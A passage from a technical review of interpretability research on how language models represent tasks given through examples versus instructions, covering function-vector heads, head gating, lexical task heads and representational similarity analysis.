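|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
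| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

In the base 3B model, for instance, inserting one of the top 20 demonstration heads raises the probability of the correct answer by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with about 0.4 points for one of the top 20 instruction heads. A few unusually strong heads account for much of the gap. The median effect of the top 20 demonstration heads is 1.3 to 2.9 times that of the top 20 instruction heads in these four models.

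Davidson and colleagues conclude that the model relies on a small set of heads to infer a task from examples, while instructions have a more diffuse effect. A higher average score would not be enough to show this. The score, called the causal indirect effect, is a change in probability, and the same contribution from a head may change the probability more after a shuffled list, where the model already expects the right kind of answer, than after irrelevant text. The scores could therefore differ in scale between the two tests regardless of how many heads take part.

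The fall in the ratio from left to right is better evidence, because a difference of scale would affect every column equally. The first column divided by the last shows how much more the top ten heads stand out from the top 100 with examples than with instructions, and it is between 1.6 and 2.1 in the four models. The median head in the whole model is consistent with this, since its effect is two to six times larger for instructions than for examples, but these median effects are no more than about a thousandth of a percentage point.

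In the OLMo-2 models, instruction FVs improved with fine-tuning, but the demonstration heads' advantage over the instruction heads also grew. The ratio for the top 20 heads rose from 2.1 in the base model to 2.7 in the final one. This does not fit a simple account in which post-training concentrates the effect of instructions in fewer, stronger heads.

Diffuse effects also make the overlap harder to interpret. If many instruction heads have similar scores, small differences determine which ones rank in the top 20. A demonstration head could contribute to instruction following and still rank just below them.

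### Heads from one prompt type, activity from the other

Davidson and colleagues tried to get past the lists with a crossed experiment, borrowing an idea from brain imaging. Neuroscientists use one task to locate a brain region and then record that region's activity during another task. In the same way, Davidson and colleagues used one type of prompt to choose the heads and the other type to record their average output. With $D$ for demonstrations and $I$ for instructions, the two crossed vectors for a task $t$ are

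$$v_t^{\,I,D}=\sum_{a_{\ell j}\in\mathcal{A}^{I}}\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t,D}\qquad\text{and}\qquad v_t^{\,D,I}=\sum_{a_{\ell j}\in\mathcal{A}^{D}}\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t,I}.$$

The first letter of the superscript is the type of prompt used to find the heads, and the second is the type used to measure their outputs. For the country-capital task, $v^{\,I,D}$ is the sum of the outputs of the 20 heads that matter most for instructions, measured when the prompt lists Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago.

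Every crossed vector was less accurate than the ordinary vectors. Crossed vectors built from instruction heads and example activity were generally better than those built from demonstration heads and instruction activity, except in the test on shuffled lists in the two base models. The difference between the two kinds of crossed vector became clearer when Davidson and colleagues inserted each vector at its best layer.

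They also built vectors from two sets of control heads. Vectors from the heads with the smallest causal effects for both prompt types left accuracy at the level of an unaltered run. Vectors from the heads with the most negative effects often reduced accuracy below that level. The effect of a crossed vector therefore depends on which 20 heads its task activity comes from.

Davidson and colleagues infer from the asymmetry that following an instruction uses heads with a minor role in learning from examples, while the heads for examples are less useful for instructions. They take this to support their view that learning from examples is more basic to language models. The controls do not test that inference. The two crossed vectors differ both in which heads they use and in the activity assigned to those heads, so either difference could explain why one works better. For instance, example activity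 might be stronger regardless of which heads supply it.

### Which heads are more useful to the other prompt type?

To explain the asymmetry, Davidson and colleagues took the heads chosen with one type of prompt and measured their average causal indirect effect when the other type supplied both the activity and the uninformative baseline. The table gives these effects in percentage points. Each figure in brackets is the effect divided by that of the heads chosen with the other type of prompt.

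| Model | Examples: demonstration heads | Examples: instruction heads | Instructions: instruction heads | Instructions: demonstration heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 (21%) | 0.36 | 0.18 (50%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 (16%) | 0.72 | 0.27 (37%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 (23%) | 0.28 | 0.10 (33%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 (25%) | 0.67 | 0.19 (28%) |

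Davidson and colleagues compare the absolute scores. In the base 3B model, instruction heads add 0.29 points in the example setting, and demonstration heads add 0.18 points in the instruction setting. Instruction heads add more than demonstration heads in all four models, which matches the claimed asymmetry.

The percentages, which are not in their paper, reverse the order of the two kinds of heads. In the same model, instruction heads achieve 21 per cent of what the best heads achieve with examples, while demonstration heads achieve 50 per cent of what the best heads achieve with instructions. Demonstration heads have the higher percentage in all four models, although the two percentages are nearly equal in the post-trained 8B model.

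Davidson and colleagues address the objection that scores might simply be higher with examples by noting that the median effect across all heads is higher for instructions in every model. But the median head does almost nothing in either setting. Its effect is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the scores in the table, so it doesn't show how high a useful head can score. The heads chosen for each setting do show this, and they score 2.2 to 4.8 times higher with examples.

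The share of the best heads' score is the fairer measure of how much one prompt type's heads contribute to the other prompt type. Comparing each group's scores across the two settings instead favours Davidson and colleagues. The instruction heads keep between 54 and 109 per cent of their score when the setting changes from instructions to examples, while the demonstration heads keep only 7 to 13 per cent of theirs when it changes from examples to instructions. On this reading, the demonstration heads are specialists. But this comparison again mixes the role of the heads with the lower scores that even the best heads get in the instruction setting.

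The heads that appear in both lists are probably among the weaker demonstration heads. In the 3B models, the lists share seven of their 20 heads, or 35 per cent. If those seven were average demonstration heads, they alone would give the instruction list about 35 per cent of the demonstration list's score, unless the other 13 heads lowered the score. The instruction list reaches only 21 and 16 per cent. In the instruction setting, the demonstration list reaches 50 and 37 per cent of the instruction list's score, so the shared heads could be average or better there.

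The accuracy results still hold as a finding about vectors. Instruction heads carry usable information about the task when the prompt contains only examples, and in most settings they produce a better crossed vector than the reverse combination does. The causal scores measure one head at a time, whereas accuracy depends on the combined effect of 20 outputs at a single layer, so the two measures can disagree. But the scores do not show that examples rely on the more basic mechanism. A model that built instruction following on top of an older mechanism for examples might well reuse the demonstration heads when it follows instructions. The reversed order would fit that history at least as well as the order Davidson and colleagues report.

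### Switching heads off

The causal indirect effect tests only whether a head is sufficient, so it doesn't show whether the model needs that head when the prompt does specify the task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed heads from 12 models and found that performance with examples depends mainly on function-vector heads. Comparing examples with instructions requires removing heads and testing which kind of prompt stops working.

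Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Causal Head Gating*. They multiplied the output of every head by a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and left the model's weights unchanged. An optimizer adjusted all the gates together to make the correct answers more likely. In the basic version, they fitted the gates twice, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0. A head that stays on despite the pressure towards 0 helps with the task, and one that turns off despite the pressure towards 1 interferes with it. If a gate follows the pressure both times, its head is irrelevant.

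The gates and the function-vector method give broadly consistent results about which heads matter for examples. On six of Todd and colleagues' tasks, heads with an unusually high causal indirect effect, as measured by patching, were far more likely than other heads to help in at least one of ten fits of the gates. Nam and colleagues regard patching as the more selective method because it finds reliable heads but misses many others that contribute.

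To compare prompt types, they fitted one set of gates to preserve performance on one format and destroy it on the other. Apart from the pressure on the gates, the optimizer minimized

$$-\log P(\text{correct}\mid\text{format to keep})+\log P(\text{correct}\mid\text{format to forget}).$$

The prompts came in two formats, either ten examples with no instruction or an instruction with one example. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on five of the six tasks and tested them on the sixth, then repeated this with each task held out in turn. Gates that only blocked particular words or answers would have failed on the held-out task.

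The gates generally transferred to the held-out task, where performance fell sharply on the forgotten format, usually with a much smaller drop on the format the gates were meant to keep. For turning singular nouns into plurals, the model started at 98 per cent accuracy with either format. Gates fitted to forget instructions reduced accuracy to 0 per cent with instructions and to 92 per cent with ten examples. Gates fitted to forget examples reduced accuracy to 0 per cent with ten examples, but also to 21 per cent with instructions.

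When the gates were meant to preserve instructions, accuracy held up on three held-out tasks: capital cities, English-to-French translation and the past tense. When they were meant to preserve examples, it held up on translation, the past tense, plurals and capitalization. Only translation and the past tense held up in both cases, and antonyms held up in neither. Nam and colleagues conclude that following instructions and learning from examples may rely on separable sets of heads, to a degree that depends on the task. They suggest that the heads that carry out a task may partly overlap with those that identify it.

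This is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than a comparison of lists, because one format can fail while the other still works. But the instruction format also contained an example, so it was not a pure test of instructions, and gates that suppress learning from examples could have harmed it just by disrupting the use of that example. An accuracy of zero is also suspiciously low, since the same model gets some of Davidson and colleagues' answers right from bare queries. Lowering the probability of the correct answer keeps improving the objective even after the model can no longer do the task, so the gates may have made the model respond wrongly to a particular layout as well as removing its knowledge of the task.

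A set of gates that works also may not show how the work is divided among heads in the unaltered model. Nam and colleagues fitted the basic gates ten times for a set of syntax problems, changing only the random seed. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, about 73 per cent of heads helped in at least one fit, but only 0.7 per cent, or about five heads, helped in all ten. For commonsense questions the figures were 68 and 3 per cent. Many combinations of heads can do the same task, and what a head does depends on which others are on. The optimizer may have found two combinations that are easy to separate, while an ordinary run uses heads from both.

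In the plural task, blocking the demonstration heads removed most of the model's accuracy with instructions, while blocking the instruction heads barely reduced its accuracy with examples. The same model's divided scores also suggest that instructions depend more on demonstration heads than examples do on instruction heads. Demonstration heads reach 37 per cent of the best score with instructions, while instruction heads reach only 16 per cent with examples. Capitalization shows the same asymmetry, but country-capital shows the opposite, so six tasks in one model cannot settle the dispute over which prompt type depends more on the other's heads.

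## Heads whose output names the task

The methods above select heads by how much they affect the answer, but Yang and colleagues selected them by what they write into the residual stream. They used the logit lens to translate head outputs into words and noticed that some heads produce words such as "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital. They called these lexical task heads. The overlap between the lexical task heads found with examples and those found with instructions is the best evidence so far that the two kinds of prompt share a representation of the task.

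### Selecting heads by their words

For each task, Yang and colleagues wrote a list of words that describe it. The country-capital list has 14 entries, all of them forms of "city" and "capital". They then ran many prompts, applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last token, and looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens. A head names the task on a given prompt if at least one of those ten tokens is on the list. It counts as a lexical task head for examples if it names the task on at least 10 per cent of the prompts with examples, and the same rule applies separately to instructions. With $P_s$ for the prompts of type $s$, $T_{10}(h,p)$ for the top ten tokens of head $h$ on prompt $p$, and $W_t$ for the word list of task $t$, the condition is

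$$\frac{1}{|P_s|}\,\Big|\big\{p\in P_s : T_{10}(h,p)\cap W_t\neq\varnothing\big\}\Big|\;\ge\;0.10.$$

A head qualifies if "cities" is among its top ten tokens on 25 of 200 example prompts, regardless of what it produces on the other 175.

The best example is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (L16 H25). The table shows some of its top tokens on six prompts.

| Prompt | Type | Top tokens of L16 H25 |
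|---|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | instruction | "cities", "towns", Chinese for "city" |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | examples | "cities", "towns", Chinese for "city" |
| The country where Band-e Amir National Park is located is | instruction | "countries", "nations" |
| Three parks with their countries, then Gizilagaj National Park: | examples | "countries", fragments such as "avel" and "ritt" |
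| The company that produces Mini E is | instruction | "companies", "firms" |
| The instrument Tom Fletcher plays is the | instruction | "azzi", "Seeder", "instruments" |

When the prompt gives examples, the head cannot be copying the word "city", because "England: London; Korea: Seoul" doesn't contain it. When the prompt gives instructions, the head might be copying, since every country-capital instruction that Yang and colleagues used contains the word "capital". Another head, in layer 23, outputs "capital", "Capital" and "CAPITAL" after "The capital city of Japan is", which looks more like copying than like a description.

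The words in the table name the kind of answer the prompt calls for. "Cities" would suit any task whose answer is a city, so L16 H25 gives only part of the mapping from a country to its capital. In the translation tasks, L24 H3 produces the name of the target language ("French", "German" or "Spanish"), whether the prompt gives instructions or examples.

Other heads produce the answer itself, such as "Tokyo" when the query is Japan. Yang and colleagues call them retrieval heads and identify them by the same rule, with the correct answer in place of the word list. Many researchers, including Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, use the term for heads that find a fact in a long text. Yang and colleagues propose that the subject "Japan" brings up many associations, including Tokyo, the Japanese language and kimonos, and that the lexical task heads steer the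 retrieval heads towards the one that fits the task. The two groups sometimes overlap. On the Tom Fletcher prompt, a head in layer 21 gives both "guitar", a possible answer, and "instruments", a description of the task.

### What 73 per cent overlap means

Yang and colleagues studied 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and 17 simple tasks, such as naming a product's maker, a country's currency or the past tense of a verb. Most of their figures come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each task they made one list of lexical task heads from examples and another from instructions, using only prompts the model answered correctly. The two lists overlapped by 73 per cent on average across the tasks.

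They do not state what this is a percentage of. Suppose each list has 30 heads. If the figure is a share of each list, the lists have about 22 heads in common. If it is a share of all the heads on at least one list, they have about 25 in common. The definition matters more when the lists differ in length. If all 20 heads on one list also appear on a list of 40, the overlap is 100 per cent of the shorter list but 50 per cent of the longer one. Under either definition, the overlap is still larger than for the function-vector heads. The four heads that Davidson and colleagues found on both of their lists in this model are 20 per cent of each list and 11 per cent of the two lists combined.

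Chance cannot explain the overlap either. The model has 1,024 heads, so even if one list held 100 of them, a randomly chosen head would be on it only about 10 per cent of the time. A stricter comparison is between the example list for one task and the instruction lists for other tasks. Yang and colleagues found that unrelated tasks often use distinct heads, while similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, share a significant part of them. Some of the 73 per cent therefore consists of heads like L16 H25, which are used for several similar tasks and output different words for each.

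The paper shows overlaps for six post-trained models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, but gives an average only for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Lexical task heads also exist in the base versions of three of these models, so they appear before post-training. For most tasks, the base version has fewer of them than the post-trained version, but they are largely the same heads and have comparable causal effects. Instruction FVs, by contrast, were much weaker in some base models. Yang and colleagues do not report how far examples and instructions share lexical task heads in base models.

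### Activity from one prompt type in place of the other

A head could name the task with both types of prompt and still affect the answer with only one of them. To test this, Yang and colleagues took queries that the model gets wrong when they stand alone, such as "Japan:" with no examples or instruction. They replaced the output of every lexical task head $h$ on the task's list $\mathcal{L}_t$ at once:

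$$a_h := \lambda\,\bar a_h^{\,t,s}\qquad\text{for all } h\in\mathcal{L}_t.$$

Here $\bar a_h^{\,t,s}$ is the head's average output on prompts of type $s$, and $\lambda$ is a number that strengthens it. The heads and queries stayed fixed, and only the source of the activity varied between examples and several wordings of the instruction.

All the sources raised accuracy to a similar degree. The heads recovered from about 10 to 90 per cent of the model's performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues take the lower figure to mean that lexical task heads are only part of how the model represents a task. They ran the experiment with heads selected from instructions and again with heads selected from examples.

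The control was to insert the same heads' activity from a related task, for instance from "The currency used in Japan is" when the goal was to get the capital. This did not have the same effect. A head shared by the two tasks therefore contributes something specific to each, as one would expect if it outputs "cities" in one case and "currency" in the other. The control used the same heads, so it cannot show whether amplifying an equal number of other heads in the same way would work as well.

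These results contrast with those of Davidson and colleagues, whose crossed vectors lost accuracy whenever the heads came from one prompt type and the activity from the other. The two studies used different heads, and they also inserted the heads' outputs differently. Davidson and colleagues added up 20 outputs and inserted the sum at a single layer, whereas Yang and colleagues put each output back at its own head and could increase its strength. Pham and colleagues compared these two ways of inserting activity, using heads chosen from instructions. Restoring each head's average output at that head gave higher accuracy in all three of their models, by up to 16 percentage points, even though they inserted the sum at the best layer for each model. Summing could therefore explain part of the loss in the crossed vectors, but nobody has yet tested this by putting Davidson and colleagues' crossed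 activity back head by head.

If a vector works in the patching test only when the strength $\lambda$ amplifies it, it may point in a useful direction but be too weak to explain the model's behaviour in an ordinary run. Equal effects also don't prove that the inserted vectors are alike.

### Activation strength and failed prompts

The same heads may represent a task under both types of prompt, but accuracy still varies a lot between prompts. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that prompts activate these heads to different degrees. When the signal is weak, another process, such as free association, determines the output. For example, when asked who makes the Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes gives the title of the film instead of the manufacturer, Dodge.

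Their first evidence is that prompts that lead to correct answers activate more of the shared heads than prompts that lead to wrong answers, and the outputs of those heads are larger on average. Some of this difference could come from how the heads were selected. They were chosen because their outputs named the task on correctly answered prompts, which excluded heads that named it mainly on failed prompts.

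Adding examples has a similar effect. More lexical task heads become active and their outputs grow. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy increased with the size of those outputs, which would fit accounts that treat examples as accumulating evidence about the task. But this correlation is weak evidence that larger outputs cause higher accuracy, because many things in the model change steadily as a prompt gets longer, and any of them would correlate with accuracy across the same prompts.

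The repair experiment is more informative. Yang and colleagues took prompts that specified the task but led to wrong answers, and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with their averages from successful prompts. Strengthening these averages corrected some of the answers. A stronger task signal can therefore correct some failures, but the experiment doesn't show whether a weak signal caused them. A stronger signal to name a company might also overcome an error that began elsewhere, such as in how the model processed the word "Bluesmobile".

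The same experiment supports the proposed link to retrieval heads. As the lexical task heads' outputs grew stronger, more retrieval heads had the correct answer among their top words, and individual retrieval heads gave that answer a higher score. The lexical task heads evidently influence later parts of the model, as a task representation should. If they only repeated an answer the model had already found, strengthening them probably would not help other heads find it.

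An example that fits two tasks can weaken the model's representation of the intended one. In one prompt, the examples pair Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a North Korean missile, with North Korea, and the query is the Bluesmobile. North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country, so the pair fits both the product-to-company task and the product-to-country task. The model answers "America". Yang and colleagues compared prompts containing this ambiguous pair with prompts containing a clear one, such as Gmail with Google, and kept the queries and the number of examples the same. With the ambiguous pair, fewer heads had outputs that named the product-to-company task, and those outputs were weaker. Heads that name the product-to-country task became more active.

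They found the same pattern in a task with lists of numbers. When $[2,5]\to2$ is followed by $[3,4]\to4$, the rule must be to pick the even number, and the model is 94 per cent accurate. When $[2,5]\to2$ is followed by $[4,3]\to4$, the rule could just as well be to pick the first number, and accuracy falls to zero. Calling this a failure is therefore a matter of convention, but the result is still useful evidence about the heads, because their activity follows the task the model carries out even when the experimenter had a different one in mind. An instruction that names the rule would remove the ambiguity, so examples and instructions can differ in accuracy even if both activate the same heads.

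### Two-step tasks and code

Lexical task heads also contribute to tasks that need two facts in succession. For example, to name the capital of the country where a landmark stands, the model has to find the country and then its capital. Yang and colleagues identified separate sets of heads for "country" and "capital". Activating both sets recovered between 12 and 50 per cent of performance across three such tasks.

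They also tested code generation, using 164 programming problems in Python and JavaScript. They looked for heads that output the name of either language, then strengthened the heads for one language while the model worked on a problem in the other. When they strengthened the Python heads moderately on JavaScript problems, the model wrote Python 90 per cent of the time. At low strength it continued in JavaScript, and at high strength it only repeated the word "Python". In the sample they print, the Python appears inside JavaScript comments, so the prompt's language still has some influence. This is a harder test than a bare query because the inserted activity has to compete with a prompt that already specifies a different language. However, the test concerns the form of the output, and they do not use it to compare examples with instructions.

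### Does the selection favour agreement?

The rule requires only one matching token in ten, on one prompt in ten, but accidental matches are rare. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so ten random tokens would include one of the 14 country-capital words about once in 900 prompts, far less often than the rule requires. However, heads can pass even when their output has little to do with the task. For country-capital examples, Yang and colleagues show a head in layer 29 whose top five words are "travel", "tour", "tourist", "tours" and "tourism". A head in layer 31 produces "wrong" and "same" both for antonyms and for the next item in a sequence. In the sequence task, it also produces "following", which is on the word list.

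General-purpose heads of this kind could raise the overlap, because they may produce the same common words after any short prompt. The threshold can also lower the overlap, since a head that names the task on 11 per cent of example prompts and 9 per cent of instruction prompts counts as unshared. In reply to the concern about thresholds, Yang and colleagues varied all three settings. Fewer heads qualified when they required more matching words or a higher share of prompts, and more qualified when they looked at more than ten tokens. But this analysis tracked only the number of heads, not the overlap between prompt types, so it doesn't show whether the 73 per cent would hold under stricter rules.

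The word lists also depend on judgement. The list for French translation contains four spellings of "French", while the list for musical instruments extends to "device" and "apparatus". Yang and colleagues had three other language models, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.2 Beta, write their own lists. With these lists, they found similar numbers of heads at similar depths in the model, so the results don't seem to depend on one group's choice of words.

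A more basic problem remains whoever writes the lists. Both prompt types have to match the same list, so any head that qualifies for both will produce similar words for both. Yang and colleagues remark that the shared heads generate the same outputs for different prompts of a task, but their selection rule guarantees much of this agreement. The rule does not guarantee that the same heads qualify for both prompt types. One head could have produced "cities" after examples and another after instructions, and their illustrations do include different heads for the two prompt types (head 3 of layer 17 for an instruction, head 4 of the same layer for examples). The 73 per cent is therefore a real finding about which heads name the task. However, the method cannot detect parts of the task representation that do not translate into words, and these may differ between the two types of prompt.

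The tasks also suit the method because they have obvious names, such as "capital", "opposite" and "French". Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not extend to tasks without a short description. Almost half of Davidson and colleagues' 50 tasks require picking a word from a list, but none of Yang and colleagues' 17 do. Their number-list task suggests how the method could fail. When the rule is to pick the even number, the heads they identify produce "pair", "two" and "duo", which may express evenness but would also describe the lists, since each contains two numbers.

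### Why the two head counts are compatible

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, examples and instructions share four of their top 20 function-vector heads and 73 per cent of their lexical task heads. These figures are compatible because they describe mostly different heads. Yang and colleagues extracted the top 20 function-vector heads themselves and found little overlap with the lexical task heads, though they do not specify whether these 20 came from examples, instructions or both. Either way, a model can use mostly the same heads to name a task from examples as from instructions, while the heads with the largest effect on its answer mostly differ between the two.

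Lexical task heads can restore up to 90 per cent of performance, yet they rarely rank among the 20 heads with the largest causal effects. One reason is that the function-vector method averages each head's score over all tasks. Suppose a head raises the probability of the right answer by 5 percentage points in three tasks about cities and does nothing in the other 47. Its average is 0.3 points, while in this model the top 20 heads average 1.5 points for examples and 0.7 for instructions. The head would probably miss both lists, although it matters for the tasks about cities. Yang and colleagues select lexical task heads separately for each task, so averaging does not exclude such heads.

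The uninformative prompts also affect how heads score. A shuffled list of capitals already suggests that the answer is a city, so a head that adds "cities" can score low. Irrelevant text in place of an instruction gives no such hint. If this explanation is right, lexical task heads should be more common among the top instruction heads than among the top demonstration heads, which researchers could check with their existing lists of heads.

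Finally, the causal indirect effect measures one head at a time, at normal strength, whereas Yang and colleagues restore all of a task's lexical task heads together and amplify them.

Choosing heads by effect also gives different results from choosing them by consistency in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, which compares open-ended and multiple-choice questions about the same concept. Function vectors, which are built from heads chosen by effect, are nearly at right angles between the two formats. Vectors built from heads chosen for a stable representation of the concept change less between formats.

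Lexical task heads may not be the main way a model performs a task. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads matter most when the prompt gives examples, especially in larger models. The experiments on lexical task heads test only whether these heads are sufficient. Switching off the shared lexical task heads, both when the prompt gives examples and when it gives an instruction, would show whether the model depends on them in both cases.

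## How similar the two representations are in direction

An attention head that matters both after examples and after an instruction could still produce different outputs in the two cases. Davidson and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine similarity between the two outputs in the heads on both their demonstration list and their instruction list.

### Inside the shared heads

For each of these heads, they compared the average outputs on the same tasks after examples, short instructions and longer instructions. The outputs after short and long instructions resembled each other more than either resembled the outputs after examples. Examples and instructions generally produced more similar outputs in later layers. Post-training made no visible difference.

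Two whole function vectors could have a low cosine just because they were built from mostly different heads, and comparing one head at a time avoids this problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, each head computes 128 numbers, and a fixed matrix turns them into a vector of 4,096 numbers for the residual stream. A single head can therefore write in at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions, and different heads may use different ones. However, the head-by-head comparison covers only the four or seven heads that are on both lists.

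Both kinds of prompt use the same question-and-answer layout, which can also raise the cosine similarity regardless of the task. Comparing prompts for different tasks, such as country-capital examples and antonym instructions, would show by how much, but Davidson and colleagues describe only comparisons between prompts for the same task.

The rise in later layers has an explanation that doesn't involve a shared task representation. Near the output, a head's activity may say more about the coming answer than about the task. Suppose a head writes $(1,0,a)$ after examples and $(0,1,a)$ after an instruction, where the first two numbers carry the task and the third carries the answer. The cosine is then

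$$\frac{a^2}{1+a^2}.$$

The cosine similarity is 0.5 when $a=1$ and 0.9 when $a=3$, although the task parts are at right angles in both cases. Averaging over queries does not completely remove the answer's part, because what the names of capitals have in common remains. Davidson and colleagues also averaged only over prompts that the model answered correctly, so both kinds of run had to reach the same kind of answer by the last layer, however the model worked out the task.

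Post-training does not bring the shared heads' outputs under instructions closer in direction to their outputs under examples, even though instruction FVs generally work better in post-trained models. The improvement could come from other heads, or from stronger outputs in the same direction, which would not change the cosine similarity.

### Representational similarity analysis

A single cosine is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares many prompts at once and tests which property of the prompts best explains the pattern of similarities. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson used it in *Causality ≠ Invariance* to find attention heads that respond to a concept the same way across formats.

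Four prompts are enough to show the procedure. Two give examples of antonyms, and two give examples of categories, such as apple paired with fruit. In each pair of prompts, one is open-ended and the other is multiple-choice.

1. Record one head's output at the last token of each prompt.
2. Calculate the cosine between every two outputs and enter the results in a matrix.
3. Make a second matrix with a 1 wherever two prompts share a concept and a 0 elsewhere.
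4. Take the entries below the diagonal of both matrices, replace them with their ranks, and correlate the ranks. The result is Spearman's $\rho$.

With the prompts in the order open-ended antonyms, multiple-choice antonyms, open-ended categories and multiple-choice categories, the two matrices might be

$$
\begin{bmatrix}1&0.8&0.3&0.1\\0.8&1&0.2&0.4\\0.3&0.2&1&0.7\\0.1&0.4&0.7&1\end{bmatrix}
\quad\text{and}\quad
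\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{bmatrix}.
$$

Of the six pairs of prompts, the two that share a concept have the highest cosines, 0.8 and 0.7, which gives $\rho=0.83$. This is the highest possible score here because the second matrix contains only ones and zeros, so many ranks are tied. The researcher can then repeat the last two steps with a matrix that marks pairs with the same format. Those pairs have cosines of 0.3 and 0.4, in the middle of the ranking, so $\rho$ is 0. This head therefore groups prompts by concept, regardless of format.

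In their experiments, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson used seven concepts (antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals) in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They wrote 50 prompts for each combination, so the matrix for each head covered 1,050 prompts and about 550,000 pairs. They tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

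### Function vectors and concept vectors

They then built function vectors from the heads with the highest average causal effect over all three formats, and concept vectors by summing the outputs of the heads with the highest RSA scores for concept. The top 20 heads for each method had only zero to four in common, depending on the model.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Within a format, function vectors had an average cosine of 0.90. If that average covers all pairs of prompts, vectors for different concepts must also have had an average cosine of at least 0.88, because only about one in seven pairs shares a concept. In that case, function vectors for antonyms and plurals can point in almost the same direction but produce different answers. A high cosine between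 the outputs for examples and instructions would therefore be weak evidence that they represent the same task, unless it exceeded the cosine between different tasks.

The function vectors still grouped by format when the researchers changed the multiple-choice prompts so that the model had to write out the chosen word, as it does for open-ended prompts, instead of giving a letter. The separation therefore can't be due only to the difference between answering with a letter and answering with a word.

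Concept vectors grouped by concept instead, though they kept a trace of the format, with an average cosine of 0.55 within a format. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier paper that used concept vectors from three heads, reports an average cosine of about 0.8 between prompts for the same concept in different languages, and about 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The selection rule favours this outcome because it picks heads for grouping prompts by concept, but it does not guarantee that a model has such heads. Opiełka and colleagues found no stable vector for the concepts "previous" and "next". Those prompts grouped by whether they used familiar lists such as weekdays, or by whether they contained words or letters.

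### Steering within and across formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* tests what the vectors do using prompts that mix examples of two tasks. A prompt might contain three examples of English antonyms and two of translation into French, with "salty" as the query. Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B gives a 49 per cent probability to the first token of the French word *salé* and only 2 per cent to "sweet". The paper then adds an antonym vector from each format and records which tokens gain the most probability, in percentage points.

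| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector worked slightly better than the concept vector when it came from the same format as the test prompt. It favoured the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet", when taken from French prompts, so it carried the language as well as the antonym task. When taken from multiple-choice prompts, it mostly made the model output an opening bracket, as if to name an option, whereas the concept vector favoured "sweet" whichever prompts it came from.

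This example shows the concept vector at its best, since the researchers tuned the vectors' strength and the number of heads on antonym prompts. Across the other concepts and models, concept vectors generally had smaller effects than function vectors within a format but more consistent ones across formats. English concept vectors also made the model give Spanish antonyms when the rest of the prompt was in Spanish. Concept vectors amplify a task the prompt already suggests, but have almost no effect on a bare query. Function vectors can make the model perform the task on a bare query, though they also carry features of the prompts they came from.

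### Layout alone can separate function vectors

In all three formats, the model has to infer the concept from three or five worked examples, not from an instruction. The multiple-choice template prints the label "Instruction" before each question, but no sentence in the prompt describes the task.

The study doesn't include instructions, which limits what it can show about them, but it is a useful control for studies that do. Its open-ended and multiple-choice prompts both convey the same mapping through examples, yet their function vectors are almost at right angles. Prompts with instructions and prompts with examples also differ in layout, since the first kind has a sentence followed by a single question and the second has a series of question-and-answer pairs. A difference between their vectors therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has two kinds of knowledge about the task.

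Multiple choice is an extreme change of layout, because the model also has to compare the options it is given. In the earlier paper by Opiełka and colleagues, a change of language had a milder effect, and function vectors from open-ended prompts still grouped by concept across languages. Adding instructions as a fourth format to the same similarity matrix would show whether instructions are further from examples than two layouts of examples are from each other, and whether the concept heads represent an instruction similarly to examples of the same concept.

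### How each kind of prompt arranges the inputs

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, compared instructions with examples directly. They examined how the model's internal states for the sentences it has to classify are arranged, not the direction of a task vector. For example, if a prompt asks for the emotion in a sentence, the states for joyful sentences should be easy to separate from those for angry ones.

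The experiments used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the main dataset of 1,000 sentences, half of them for testing, and labelled each sentence by sentiment, topic and intent, with five categories for each. The instruction prompt described the task as text classification and listed the possible categories. The example prompts contained between 1 and 40 labelled sentences, and a control prompt contained neither the instruction nor examples.

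Their measure of separability is called manifold capacity. It starts from the cloud of points that represents the sentences in each category. The points are projected at random into fewer and fewer dimensions, until a flat boundary can no longer reliably separate one category from the rest. If the transition happens at $D^*$ dimensions and there are $P$ categories, the capacity is

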